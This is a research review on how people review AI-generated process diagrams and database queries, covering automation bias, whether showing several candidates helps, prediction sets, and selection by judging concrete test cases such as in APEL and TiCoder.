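Modelling experience should help most when an error is in the symbols. In Haisjackl and colleagues' study, experienced modellers found most of the faults in ordinary gateways but missed most of those in the less familiar event-based gateway. General experience with diagrams evidently didn't make up for not knowing that symbol.

People can know a notation's symbols and still misunderstand what a model allows. Siu and colleagues summarise a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer of students in a formal specification course who used Z, a mathematical notation for describing software. The students were right 89% of the time about the symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations that the specification left incomplete. The same decline would be a problem for a reviewer of process models, who may recognise a parallel gateway but not work out that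 it lets the clerk pay too early.

Students and researchers who knew another notation, linear temporal logic, tended to do well at translating formulas into English but made many more mistakes translating English into formulas. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers, who only have to read, though a reviewer can translate a rule correctly and still not know whether it is the right rule.

#### Trained readers and everyday reasoning

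Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z didn't always reason logically about specifications. According to Siu and colleagues, the participants often used the same shortcuts that people use with ordinary language. One is matching bias, in which people think a case is relevant because its wording matches the rule.

Matching bias could mislead a reviewer of the invoice process, where the rule is that if an invoice exceeds 1,000 euros, the manager approves it. A reviewer with this bias would look for large invoices that the manager approves, because the rule mentions both. Those cases can't reveal a breach, so the reviewer should look for a large invoice paid without the manager's approval.

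Vinter and colleagues also found that people reasoned more informally when a specification referred to real things. This could be a particular problem for domain experts. Every box in Candidate C has a familiar name, and a clerk who reads "Approve invoice" and "Pay invoice" may assume the usual order without checking the one in the diagram. Domain experience would then make the clerk more likely to miss the error. This is a conjecture, since nobody in these experiments was reviewing a description of their own work, but it is a reason not to assume that the person who knows a process best will read a diagram of it most accurately.

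Years of experience with formal methods was the best predictor of accurate interpretation, ahead of the type of training people had received. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In Siu and colleagues' own experiment, familiarity with formal methods helped only a little. The two results are compatible because people can say they are familiar with a notation after one course.

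None of this shows how much modelling experience helps people choose among process models. The survey by Klievtsova and colleagues doesn't show it either, because none of the diagrams it included were wrong.

### Experience with AI tools

A little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, and could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how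 much they know.

The top of their scale doesn't represent expertise, though. Familiarity with AI, such as having read about it in the news, made up 40% of the score, and experience, such as programming or using AI applications, another 40%. The other 20% came from two quiz questions about how AI works. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that only 25 of the 9,000 people answered them correctly. The survey also dates from 2022, when few people had used a language model. It is decent evidence that slight exposure to AI can increase reliance on it, but weak evidence about people who know AI well.

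#### Military cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, where all cadets receive some training in working with AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

Participants could check the AI's advice on the easier images against a guide. When that advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of cases and the public in about 18%. These figures are adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. Kahn and colleagues' headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

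The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI can improve how people use it. But an individual's AI background didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways, most obviously in how well they did the task. They got 77% of the practice images right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to their first answer, so changing it on advice isn't much of a bias. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores, but five images give only a rough measure of ability.

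Kahn and colleagues' figure for rejected advice doesn't show whether the cadets were better judges than the public or just harder to persuade. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that the cadets were no more stubborn. But the figure can't be taken literally, because only about half the advice was correct, and both groups would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. The researchers probably counted everyone who kept their first answer, including people who already agreed with the AI.

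The cadets did respond more than the public to information about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, whereas the public made almost no distinction. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, but it couldn't help the cadets here because the researchers assigned the description independently of whether the advice was correct.

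#### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

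The doctors who received error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. The 76.1% covers cases with sound advice as well as cases with flawed advice. If the second group also scored 90.5% when the advice was sound, they were right only about 62% of the time when it was wrong.

The doctors did not have to look at the recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes doctors who may never have seen the errors.

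The course didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice. We don't know whether it helped at all, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse. The trial does show that people who have learned that language models make mistakes don't necessarily catch them. The doctors knew that the advice could be wrong, but they still needed medical judgement to work out which diagnosis was wrong.

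### Do people do better when they have a stake in the task?

Many experiments on automation bias use people who neither know the subject nor care about the outcome. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue that this makes the bias look worse than it is among professionals. Their paper, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviews studies of AI systems that help people analyse data and make decisions, and compares those that found automation bias with those that didn't.

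Five of the studies that found bias asked crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, to do things such as predict whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested domain experts on tasks that weren't part of their work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the reported bias may come from people who have no reason to check carefully.

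The pattern is suggestive, but the count is small and not quite consistent, since the paper states that nine studies found bias and then describes ten. The experts in these studies also had more reason to care than the crowd workers, and they knew more. A nurse who spots a wrong recommendation about a patient may have been more careful than a crowd worker, or may have already known the right answer.

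Two experiments suggest that motivation is the less important of the two. In *Bias in the Loop*, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, while participants missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the emissions rules to spot. In the mammography experiment, qualified professionals did a task from their own job, and wrong advice still misled them most of the time. However, no patient depended on their answers, and a small bonus isn't the same incentive as having to live with a bad process for years.

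Ziadeh and Knoche's argument is strongest as a warning about what researchers have tested. Only 12 of the 41 papers they examined recruited the domain experts the system was meant for. Results from crowd workers may therefore underestimate how well an accounts clerk would review the invoice process. But the clerk also has other work waiting, which lab participants seldom do.

### Which experience helps with which error?

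The evidence supports choosing reviewers by the errors they need to catch. Most of it comes from outside process modelling, so the matches below between reviewers and errors are partly inference.

| Error in the diagram | Experience most likely to help | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type of gateway | Notation, including that particular symbol | Fair, from one small BPMN study |
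| A valid diagram that shows usual practice instead of this firm's | Domain | Fair, but from medicine |
| A familiar task at the wrong point, as in Candidate C | Notation and domain together | Indirect |
| A missing step or exception | Domain, with less protection than for visible errors | Weak |

The table has no row for experience with AI tools because nobody has shown that it helps with a particular type of error. Such experience may help people decide which drafts to check more closely.

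Domain experience probably improves judgement, since the veteran radiologists resisted more wrong ratings without doing worse on the correct ones. It also seems to raise confidence, and the mammography experiment can't separate the two effects. People who know a notation can be more confident than their skill justifies, as were the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment who knew formal methods.

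AI assistance can also make people feel more capable than their results justify. In *Designing A Framework for Process Modelling using Large Language Models*, Monsma compared people who built a process model with an AI assistant to people who built one by hand. Those with the assistant found the work easier and more efficient. Experts rated the two groups' models about equally on average, but the AI-assisted ones varied more. The sample was small and the participants built models rather than reviewing them, but the result suggests that finding a review easier with AI is not a reliable sign of doing it well.

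Attitudes to AI mostly seem to affect how willing reviewers are to reject its suggestions. The sceptical participants in *Bias in the Loop* rejected more suggestions, both correct and wrong, which helped in a test where wrong suggestions were common. With a language model that is usually right, equally sceptical reviewers would reject more good diagrams and catch fewer bad ones.

Job title and years of experience are therefore poor substitutes for seeing how someone reviews. Yu and colleagues found that experience didn't predict which radiologists would benefit from AI, so they recommend measuring each radiologist's performance with the system on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. For process models, those cases would have to include both correct and incorrect diagrams. If all the diagrams were incorrect, a reviewer who rejects more of them would score higher even if they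 were no better at telling correct from incorrect.

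## Does showing several candidates help more than showing one?

Showing several candidates is more useful than showing one only if the reviewer chooses among them better than the software does, since the alternative is to use the draft the software ranks first.

### The break-even point

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the top-ranked candidate is correct, *c* the coverage (how often at least one candidate is correct) and *s* the selection accuracy (how often the reviewer then picks a correct one). Choosing from the set then gives a correct result in *c* × *s* of all cases, and taking the top candidate gives one in *a* of them. Choosing is better only if *c* × *s* is greater than *a*, which means:

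*s* > *a* / *c*

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for database queries, the top candidate was correct for 72% of questions and at least one of 16 candidates was correct for 94%. To match the top candidate, reviewers would have to pick correctly 77% of the time when a correct candidate was present (0.72 / 0.94). In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), programmers who chose among five code suggestions succeeded only 40% of the time. At that rate, reviewers would end up with a correct query for 38% of questions (0.94 × 0.40), compared with 72% if they always took the top candidate. The two sets of figures come from different tasks, so they only illustrate the trade-off.

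The break-even point also depends on how hard the questions are:

| Database questions | Top candidate correct (*a*) | Coverage of 16 candidates (*c*) | Selection accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87% | 98% | 89% |
| Medium | 80% | 96% | 83% |
| Hard | 56% | 98% | 57% |
| Extra hard | 45% | 81% | 56% |

Extra candidates can help most on hard questions, where the first one is often wrong. But reviewers probably also choose less accurately on those questions, so the lower selection accuracy they need there isn't necessarily easier to reach. These queries came from Codex, an early OpenAI language model for code, and newer models get more queries right on the first try. If the top candidate were correct 95% of the time and coverage were 99%, reviewers would have to choose correctly 96% of the time to match the top candidate alone, and even perfect choices would gain only four percentage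 points.

The requirement is lower for the process diagrams in Klievtsova and colleagues' second dataset. The break-even point is 71%, because 10 of 21 diagrams were correct under the better set of instructions and coverage was 14 out of 21. Both diagrams were correct for four descriptions, so either choice was right. Only one was correct for ten others, and the reviewer would have to choose correctly for more than six of them, while choosing at random would get about five right. The requirement is barely above chance because the second diagram was nearly as likely to be correct as the first, whereas most of the 16 database queries were wrong.

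The formula assumes that nobody checks the top candidate, but a reviewer who sees only that one can still reject it, which keeps some wrong queries out of use. If reviewers accepted queries at the rates Kaufman and colleagues found for assertions, they would accept about 53 correct and 14 wrong queries out of 100 top-ranked ones and send back the rest. A reviewer who had to choose one of 16 candidates each time, with a selection accuracy of 40%, would put 62 wrong queries into use.

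### Does disagreement make people think?

Next to Candidate A, the early payment in Candidate C stands out and gives the reviewer a reason to ask which order the firm follows.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people handle such contradictions. They first asked 252 participants which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three generated passages on the question and answered three comprehension questions. The correct passages named the United Kingdom, and the wrong ones named Germany.

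When people read two passages, contradictions between them improved comprehension slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but there was no reliable effect when people read three. The benefit with two passages appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many passages were correct. Some participants said the contradiction made them stop and compare. With three passages, some went with the majority.

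The researchers also counted how many people gave up their first answer when most of the passages contradicted it. Combining their groups gives this picture:

| Passages | Began wrong, switched to a correct majority | Began right, switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three, all in agreement | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

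Disagreement made people about 25 percentage points less likely to switch whether the majority was right or wrong, so they became more cautious but no better at telling the two cases apart. The groups were small, and because this was a comprehension test, some participants may have reported what the passages stated rather than what they believed.

### When every candidate has the same error

Fifteen of the 16 people who began with the right answer abandoned it when all their passages repeated the same mistake. A single wrong passage also persuaded all three people who began with the right answer and saw only one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that repeating a mistake is more persuasive than stating it once, but the extra passages didn't protect people from the mistake.

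Agreement among candidates is weak evidence that they are correct when the same language model generated them all from the same description. If they all show the usual order of steps instead of the order the firm follows, a reviewer could easily take their agreement as confirmation that the order is right.

Comparing candidates also draws attention to their differences and away from anything they all leave out, such as the step for refused invoices.

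It is unclear how often candidates share errors. In Klievtsova and colleagues' second dataset, both diagrams were wrong for 7 of the 21 descriptions, about as many as we would expect if failures under the two sets of instructions were unrelated. This is mildly encouraging, but the sample is small and the count doesn't show whether the two diagrams contained the same mistake. Drafts produced with identical instructions may share more errors.

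### Overlooking the right answer

People can miss the right answer even when it is on the screen. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues. Members of the public read medical scenarios written by doctors, including one about a young man who developed a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide where to seek care, using either a chatbot or their usual sources.

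*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that, in the trial of 1,298 participants, language models given the full text of each scenario identified the right condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do next, which the models alone got right just over 56% of the time and people using them about 44%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

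Participants with a chatbot chose the right place to seek care no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name the right condition. One of the researchers explains in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but participants didn't always notice or remember it. In effect, they had good and bad candidates scattered through a chat.

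The chatbots did not always suggest the right condition, though, so the drop from 95% to 34% doesn't measure selection accuracy. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half the mistakes seemed to result from user error, such as leaving out important symptoms. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. An accounts clerk who forgets to mention refused invoices creates the same problem, which asking for more candidates won't solve.

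The language models in the trial are no longer current. OpenAI told the reporter that its newer models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That should help when information is missing, but it may not help people recognise the right answer.

### Lists built to contain the right answer

A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate, for example 92% of the time. The usual method is called conformal prediction:

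1. The software scores every possible answer by how likely it seems.
2. Developers test it on questions with known answers and find the score that the right answer reaches 92% of the time.
3. For each new question, the software lists every answer that reaches this score.

The software may give one answer when a case is clear and four when it is doubtful, so the length of the list shows how uncertain it is. The stated rate is an average over questions like those in the test, so it may not hold for a particular group of questions, such as those with long lists.

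In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such lists with 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. They worked with no help, with a fixed list of three suggestions, or with a prediction set of varying length, and could always give an answer that wasn't on the list.

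| Task | Top suggestion correct | Coverage of prediction sets | Selection accuracy needed | Did people with sets beat the top suggestion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 94% | 89% | Yes |
| Emotions | 67% | 92% | 73% | No |
| Names | 91% | 98% | 93% | No |

People were more accurate with prediction sets than with no help in all three tasks. Prediction sets also worked better than the fixed lists, which contained the right answer about as often. In the emotion task, people scored 59% with prediction sets and 55% with a fixed list of three suggestions. They would have scored 67% by always choosing the software's top suggestion, but they couldn't do this because the researchers hid the ranking.

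The software did worse than people only in the object task, where even participants without help beat it. Human choice helps most when people have knowledge that the software lacks. A domain expert who can read the diagrams could have such knowledge.

There is less evidence comparing a set directly with a single suggestion. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites an experiment in which sets improved accuracy more than single answers did. Cresswell and colleagues criticise another such comparison by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, who hand-picked some of the images to highlight cases where the top suggestion was wrong. This selection favours the sets because it lowers *a*, and therefore the accuracy people need to reach.

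*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the best way for a person to use a prediction set as underdefined. Someone who knows that a list of three candidates contains the right answer 92% of the time still doesn't know how likely each candidate is to be right.

Process models would be harder to handle this way. The participants chose among 10 or 20 short labels, but an invoice process has no fixed list of possible diagrams. To set the threshold, developers would also need many diagrams already known to be right or wrong, and good references are scarce.

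### How many candidates should a reviewer see?

An extra candidate raises coverage but also gives the reviewer another chance to choose wrongly. Suppose three candidates have a coverage of 90% and reviewers pick correctly 80% of the time, which gives a correct result in 72% of cases. If five candidates raise coverage to 93%, selection accuracy must stay above 77% for the longer list to do better. A longer list also takes more time to read. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, two participants who chose wrongly had tested only some of the five suggestions.

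Shorter lists have generally worked better. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large experiment in which people were more likely to find the right answer in smaller sets. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the sets in the emotion task from an average of 2.5 suggestions to 2.8, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%, though so small a difference could be due to chance.

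In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) varied the number of options. They had 274 people watch simulated delivery drones and gave them seven seconds to choose an action in an emergency. The software left one, two, four or six actions available, and in the scored rounds exactly one of them would save the drone. People with only the correct action available did best, which is unsurprising because they had no wrong action to choose. Average accuracy tended to fall as the number of options rose from two to six, but the differences were not statistically significant.

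This may be because the researchers kept the wrong options that people had picked most often in an earlier study, so even the shortest list that offered a choice included a tempting mistake. For process models, one plausible wrong diagram like Candidate C may do more harm than several obviously bad ones.

Participants given a single option also felt less in control than those with a choice, and they found the work less meaningful than those with two or six options did. Both gaps grew during the experiment, but ten rounds are too few to show whether this would eventually make reviewers careless.

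#### Ranking before the person chooses

Software can also remove weak candidates before a person sees them. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, with 1,600 people playing a game about stopping a wildfire. At each step, the software rated every burning square, and the player chose one to put out from those rated close to the best. The researchers varied how close the rating had to be, from allowing only the top-rated square to allowing all of them.

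Players did best when they had few options but still had a choice to make. They scored about 30% better than players without help and about 2% better than the software alone. The 2% gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results. It is still notable, because people with prediction sets did worse than the software in two of Cresswell and colleagues' three tasks.

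This approach needs a good way to rate candidates. The wildfire software had learned from playing the game, where burned squares are easy to count. No comparable score exists for whether a diagram matches how a firm works. A rating as poor as the arrow count, which put Candidate C above Candidate B, could eliminate a correct diagram before the reviewer saw it.

### Why "none of these" matters

Without a "none of these" option, reviewers shown 16 candidate queries would have to pick a wrong one for 6% of the database questions, and for 19% of the hardest ones. Reviewers shown Klievtsova and colleagues' two diagrams per description would have to pick a wrong diagram for a third of the descriptions.

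If coverage is 67% and a reviewer's selection accuracy is 80%, then for 100 process descriptions the reviewer picks a correct diagram for 54 and a wrong one for 13. The other 33 have no correct diagram to pick, so without a "none of these" option, 46 wrong diagrams go into use. If the reviewer used that option for 20 of the 33, the number would fall to 26. The firm would have no more correct diagrams, but it would know which 20 processes still needed one.

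The option also requires the reviewer to judge whether any candidate is correct, rather than just find the best one, which may be the least bad of three wrong ones. Affirmation bias could make them too ready to find a candidate acceptable. Siu and colleagues' idea of asking which of several specifications is valid can't avoid this bias if the reviewer has to pick one, because they must then call one of them valid.

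Letting people reject the list can reduce accuracy when the list is good. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, people who had to choose from the set did better than people who could go outside it. But Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that when a compulsory set omits the right answer, it harms people who would have found that answer on their own. They found a trade-off between this harm and average accuracy.

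How often the list contains the right answer largely determines whether it is riskier to let reviewers reject every candidate or to make them choose one. If 98% of lists contain the right answer, most people who reject a list are making a mistake. If only 67% do, forcing a choice guarantees an error in a third of cases. Rejecting all the candidate process diagrams is also safer than replacing one label with another, because the reviewer sends the work back instead of committing the firm to a different answer.

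It is not known how well reviewers of process models would use the option to reject every candidate. In the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues' participants chose answers outside the prediction sets 8% of the time. The sets lacked the right answer equally often, but these may not have been the same cases. A proper test would include some sets of diagrams with no correct candidate, and measure how often reviewers reject those sets and how often they reject sets that contain a correct one.

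## Can people choose better by judging behaviour instead of reading the model?

People probably choose better when they judge what the candidates do in a particular case, at least with database queries and short programs. Software runs the candidates on a small case where their results differ, and the reviewer says which result is right. An accounts clerk who doesn't know what the plus sign in a model means can still say whether the firm may pay a 5,000-euro invoice before the manager approves it.

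Reading is unreliable even for specialists. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request for the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. One candidate query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. If Alice Smith has a cat and Alice Jones has a dog, the query returns "Alice" although neither student has both pets. The query sounds right, but anyone shown these students, their pets and the result can tell that the result is wrong without knowing any SQL.

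### How APEL finds a question worth asking

Zhong and colleagues built a system called APEL that looks for such cases automatically. It handles each request in five steps:

1. Codex writes about 4,000 queries. The software discards those that don't run and groups together those that return the same results on 1,000 random databases.
2. The 16 largest groups become the candidates. Each starts with a probability based on how many queries are in its group.
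3. The software searches for a small database, with at most 30 rows, on which the likeliest candidates return different results.
4. A person sees the request, the database and up to six results, and picks the right result or "none of the above".
5. The software raises the probability of every candidate that produces the chosen result and lowers the others.

Each person answers up to three questions per request. The software stops early if one candidate's probability passes 90%.

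Step 5 uses Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and people pick the right candidate's result 85% of the time. (Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that people know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random, which gives 85% with two results.) If someone picks the second candidate's result, the software multiplies each probability by the chance of getting that answer if the candidate were right:

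- First candidate: 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09
- Second candidate: 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34

Dividing each by their sum, 0.43, gives new probabilities of 0.21 and 0.79. Another answer in favour of the second candidate would raise its probability to 0.96 and end the questions, while an answer against it would return that probability to 0.4.

The software uses the same arithmetic to choose the database. It measures uncertainty about the right candidate as entropy, which is zero bits when one candidate is certain to be right and one bit when two are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97 bits, and the question above would reduce this by about 0.38 bits on average. A database on which both candidates return the same result would not reduce it. To find a good database, the software generates many large random ones, keeps the most informative, and repeatedly deletes 5% of its rows in a way meant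 to keep it informative.

This calculation treats a person's answers as independent, but someone who has misunderstood the request may get two questions wrong for the same reason. The software would then assign a very high probability to the wrong query.

### Students who had never used SQL

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no SQL experience and weren't studying computer science. After a 12-minute video, the students answered questions about 240 requests from Spider, a widely used collection of database questions with queries written by experts. Two or three students worked on each request, and the databases they saw averaged about eight rows.

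| Difficulty | Coverage | Codex's top candidate correct | Students' choice correct | Original expert query correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91% | 78% | 83% | 93% |
| Medium | 91% | 65% | 80% | 78% |
| Hard | 92% | 43% | 73% | 63% |
| Extra hard | 69% | 36% | 47% | 50% |
| All | 88% | 59% | 75% | 75% |

The students' answers led to the correct query for 75% of the requests, as many as the experts had got right and more than Codex's 59%. (Codex scored 72% on the larger set of questions, partly because the researchers compared its queries with the original expert queries, which contained errors.) When a correct candidate was available, the students' answers led to it 85% of the time, above the break-even point of 67%. The students' answers helped most on hard requests, where Codex was often wrong but usually had a correct query among its candidates.

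Individual students picked the right result only 72% of the time. The 75% came from a calculation that combined several students' picks with Codex's starting probabilities, so a firm that asks a single clerk shouldn't expect the same benefit.

Some of the students' mistakes came from ambiguous requests, such as one for the number of friends Kyle has, when the database contained two students called Kyle. Other mistakes came from the questions the software had chosen, such as one that required averaging eight nine-digit numbers. Some students found the work boring and said they wouldn't do it again, which would be a problem for a reviewer who has to do it every week.

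The experiment had no group that chose among the same candidates by reading them. It shows that people who can't read a query can improve on the language model's first choice, but not how they compare with people who can read it. Two of the researchers also used APEL to prepare the answer key, which could favour the queries that APEL tends to select. To limit this bias, they kept the original expert query whenever the request was ambiguous. Spider's corresponding author agreed with their corrections.

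### Experts write wrong queries too

The students matched the experts partly because the experts had made many errors. Zhong and colleagues corrected 61 of the 240 expert queries, or about a quarter. One query for the youngest person returned a single name even if two people were tied for youngest. Another was supposed to list every singer with their number of concerts but left out singers who had given none. A third counted countries with a republican government but missed those listed as a "Federal Republic".

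Some of these were deliberate simplifications. Spider's creators preferred short queries because the language models of the time could learn them more easily. But the simplified query still returns the wrong list to a person who needs the list of singers.

Newer collections have similar problems. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) report errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. One query swapped latitude and longitude, so it looked up the weather in the wrong place. These rates also include ambiguous questions and mistakes in the background information, so the share of faulty queries is lower.

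The rate also depends on who does the checking. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's full development set, or 27%. Jin and Zhu found a higher rate in Mini-Dev, which is a selection from that set, so either the selection has unusually many errors or they marked more strictly. Most of the examples *MCI-SQL* corrected had a clear question and a faulty query, and the most common fault was logic that didn't match the question.

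Jin and Zhu found many of the errors by checking behaviour. A language model ran small test queries against each database and reported anything suspicious, and people then decided whether each report was an error. They confirmed 83% of the reports for BIRD Mini-Dev. The collection's creators had used independent annotators followed by an expert review, but had still missed these errors.

### Judging tests before choosing a program

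Fakhoury and colleagues built TiCoder, a system for Python programs. It shows the user a test, made up of an input and a proposed output, and the user says whether the output is right. TiCoder then removes every program that contradicts the answer.

To pick a useful test, TiCoder runs each one on all the remaining programs. It counts how many pass and how many fail, then divides the smaller count by the larger. With five programs, a test that two pass and three fail scores 0.67, a one-to-four split scores 0.25, and a test that all five pass scores zero. An even split is best because either answer then removes about half the programs. Unlike APEL's rule, this one doesn't account for how likely each program is to be correct.

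The rule also ignores programs that crash, so it can produce a pointless question. For a function that counts zeros in a list, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Eight programs passed it and 11 failed, a score of 0.73, but another 61 crashed. The intended function wasn't meant to handle empty lists, so the right answer is "undefined", which removes no programs.

#### From 40% to 84%

In the experiment, 15 programmers each had three short tasks. For each task they saw programs from a set of five, of which one was correct and four had bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. They could run the programs, and had to say which one was correct, if any. Everyone used a different version of the assistant for each task:

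| Version | Correct choices | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All five programs, no tests | 40% | 328 seconds |
| First judge two tests as pass or fail | 84% | 284 seconds |
| First supply the output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

Judging tests made a clear difference (p = 0.001), but the gain from supplying outputs and the differences in time could be due to chance. Participants found the task less demanding with either kind of test. Since 84% of 15 attempts isn't a whole number, the researchers probably adjusted the percentages or left out some attempts.

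Part of the gain comes from having fewer programs to choose from. Participants who answered the test questions correctly saw three or four programs instead of five, which raises the chance of guessing the correct one from 20% to between 25% and 33%. This increase is far too small to explain a rise of 44 percentage points. The tests also helped people understand the task. In one task, participants without tests struggled with the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they thought of an example. A group that saw the tests but still had to choose from all five programs would have shown how much this better understanding helped.

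The conditions also favoured the method, because the researchers chose tasks for which the language model could write tests that exposed the bugs, and made sure that each test caught one or two of the faulty programs. In everyday use, some bugs would get past every test.

#### Recognising an answer or producing it

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it. When people had to work out the answer themselves, half said 3, probably because they noticed the gap after 2 and forgot about zero.

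Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might have accepted 3 if the software had proposed it, which would be affirmation bias again, on a smaller question. But in another task, where both proposed outputs were wrong, everyone who judged them rejected them. Judging an output is easier than producing one, but it probably works best when the proposed output is right or obviously wrong.

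#### The cost of one wrong answer

In TiCoder, a single wrong answer permanently removes the correct program, and the participant can then succeed only by saying that none of the programs is correct. APEL tolerates mistakes better because a later right answer can undo a wrong one.

The risk grows with the number of questions. Fakhoury and colleagues used 427 Python tasks and a simulated user who never makes a mistake. GPT-4 Turbo's first program was correct for 70% of the tasks. One pass-or-fail question per task raised this to 81%, and five raised it to 83%.

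Now suppose the user gets each question right 95% of the time, independently of the others. After one question, the result would be correct for about 77% of tasks (0.81 × 0.95). After five, the user would have got all five right only 77% of the time, so the result would be correct for about 64% of tasks, which is worse than asking no questions. If wrong answers are irreversible, it is better to ask one or two good questions and stop. Fakhoury and colleagues also recommend letting users skip a question they aren't sure about.

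### Asking the clerk about a 5,000-euro invoice

For process models, the software would have to ask whether a particular order of steps is allowed. In the invoice example, a 500-euro invoice can't distinguish Candidates A and C, because both have the clerk check, pay and archive it. For a 5,000-euro invoice, Candidate A allows only the order check, approve, pay, archive, while Candidate C also allows check, pay, approve, archive. So the software should ask, "May the clerk pay a 5,000-euro invoice before the manager has approved it?" If the clerk says no, Candidate C is ruled out.

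A query returns one result for a given database, but a process model can allow the steps for an invoice to happen in several orders. If the software ran Candidate C once and the approval came first, the clerk would see nothing wrong. The software has to find an order that one candidate allows and another forbids, and ask about it. This should help with affirmation bias, because reviewers who tend to stop at the first acceptable case would be shown the unacceptable one.

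The wording of the question matters too. A clerk asked what normally happens may describe the usual order, even if the firm allows exceptions. The question has to be about what is allowed, and it has to include "it depends" as a possible answer for firms that pay trusted suppliers first.

The software must match Candidate B's "Enter transfer" and "Release transfer" together to "Pay invoice", or it will treat every renamed task as a disagreement. Once it has matched the tasks, Candidates A and B behave the same way, and no question about an invoice can or should separate them.

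The software would never ask about refused invoices, because all three candidates leave them out. A comment field might catch some of these gaps. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, one request was for the recording company that was founded first, but the database gave only the founding years of orchestras. None of the candidate queries could show this mismatch, but one of the students noticed it and mentioned it in the comments. A clerk thinking about a particular large invoice may likewise ask what happens if the manager refuses it, but a firm can't count on that.

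### Has anyone tried this with process models?

Nobody appears to have tested whether such questions help people choose the correct process model from several, though researchers have built most of the parts.

#### Questions about the order of events

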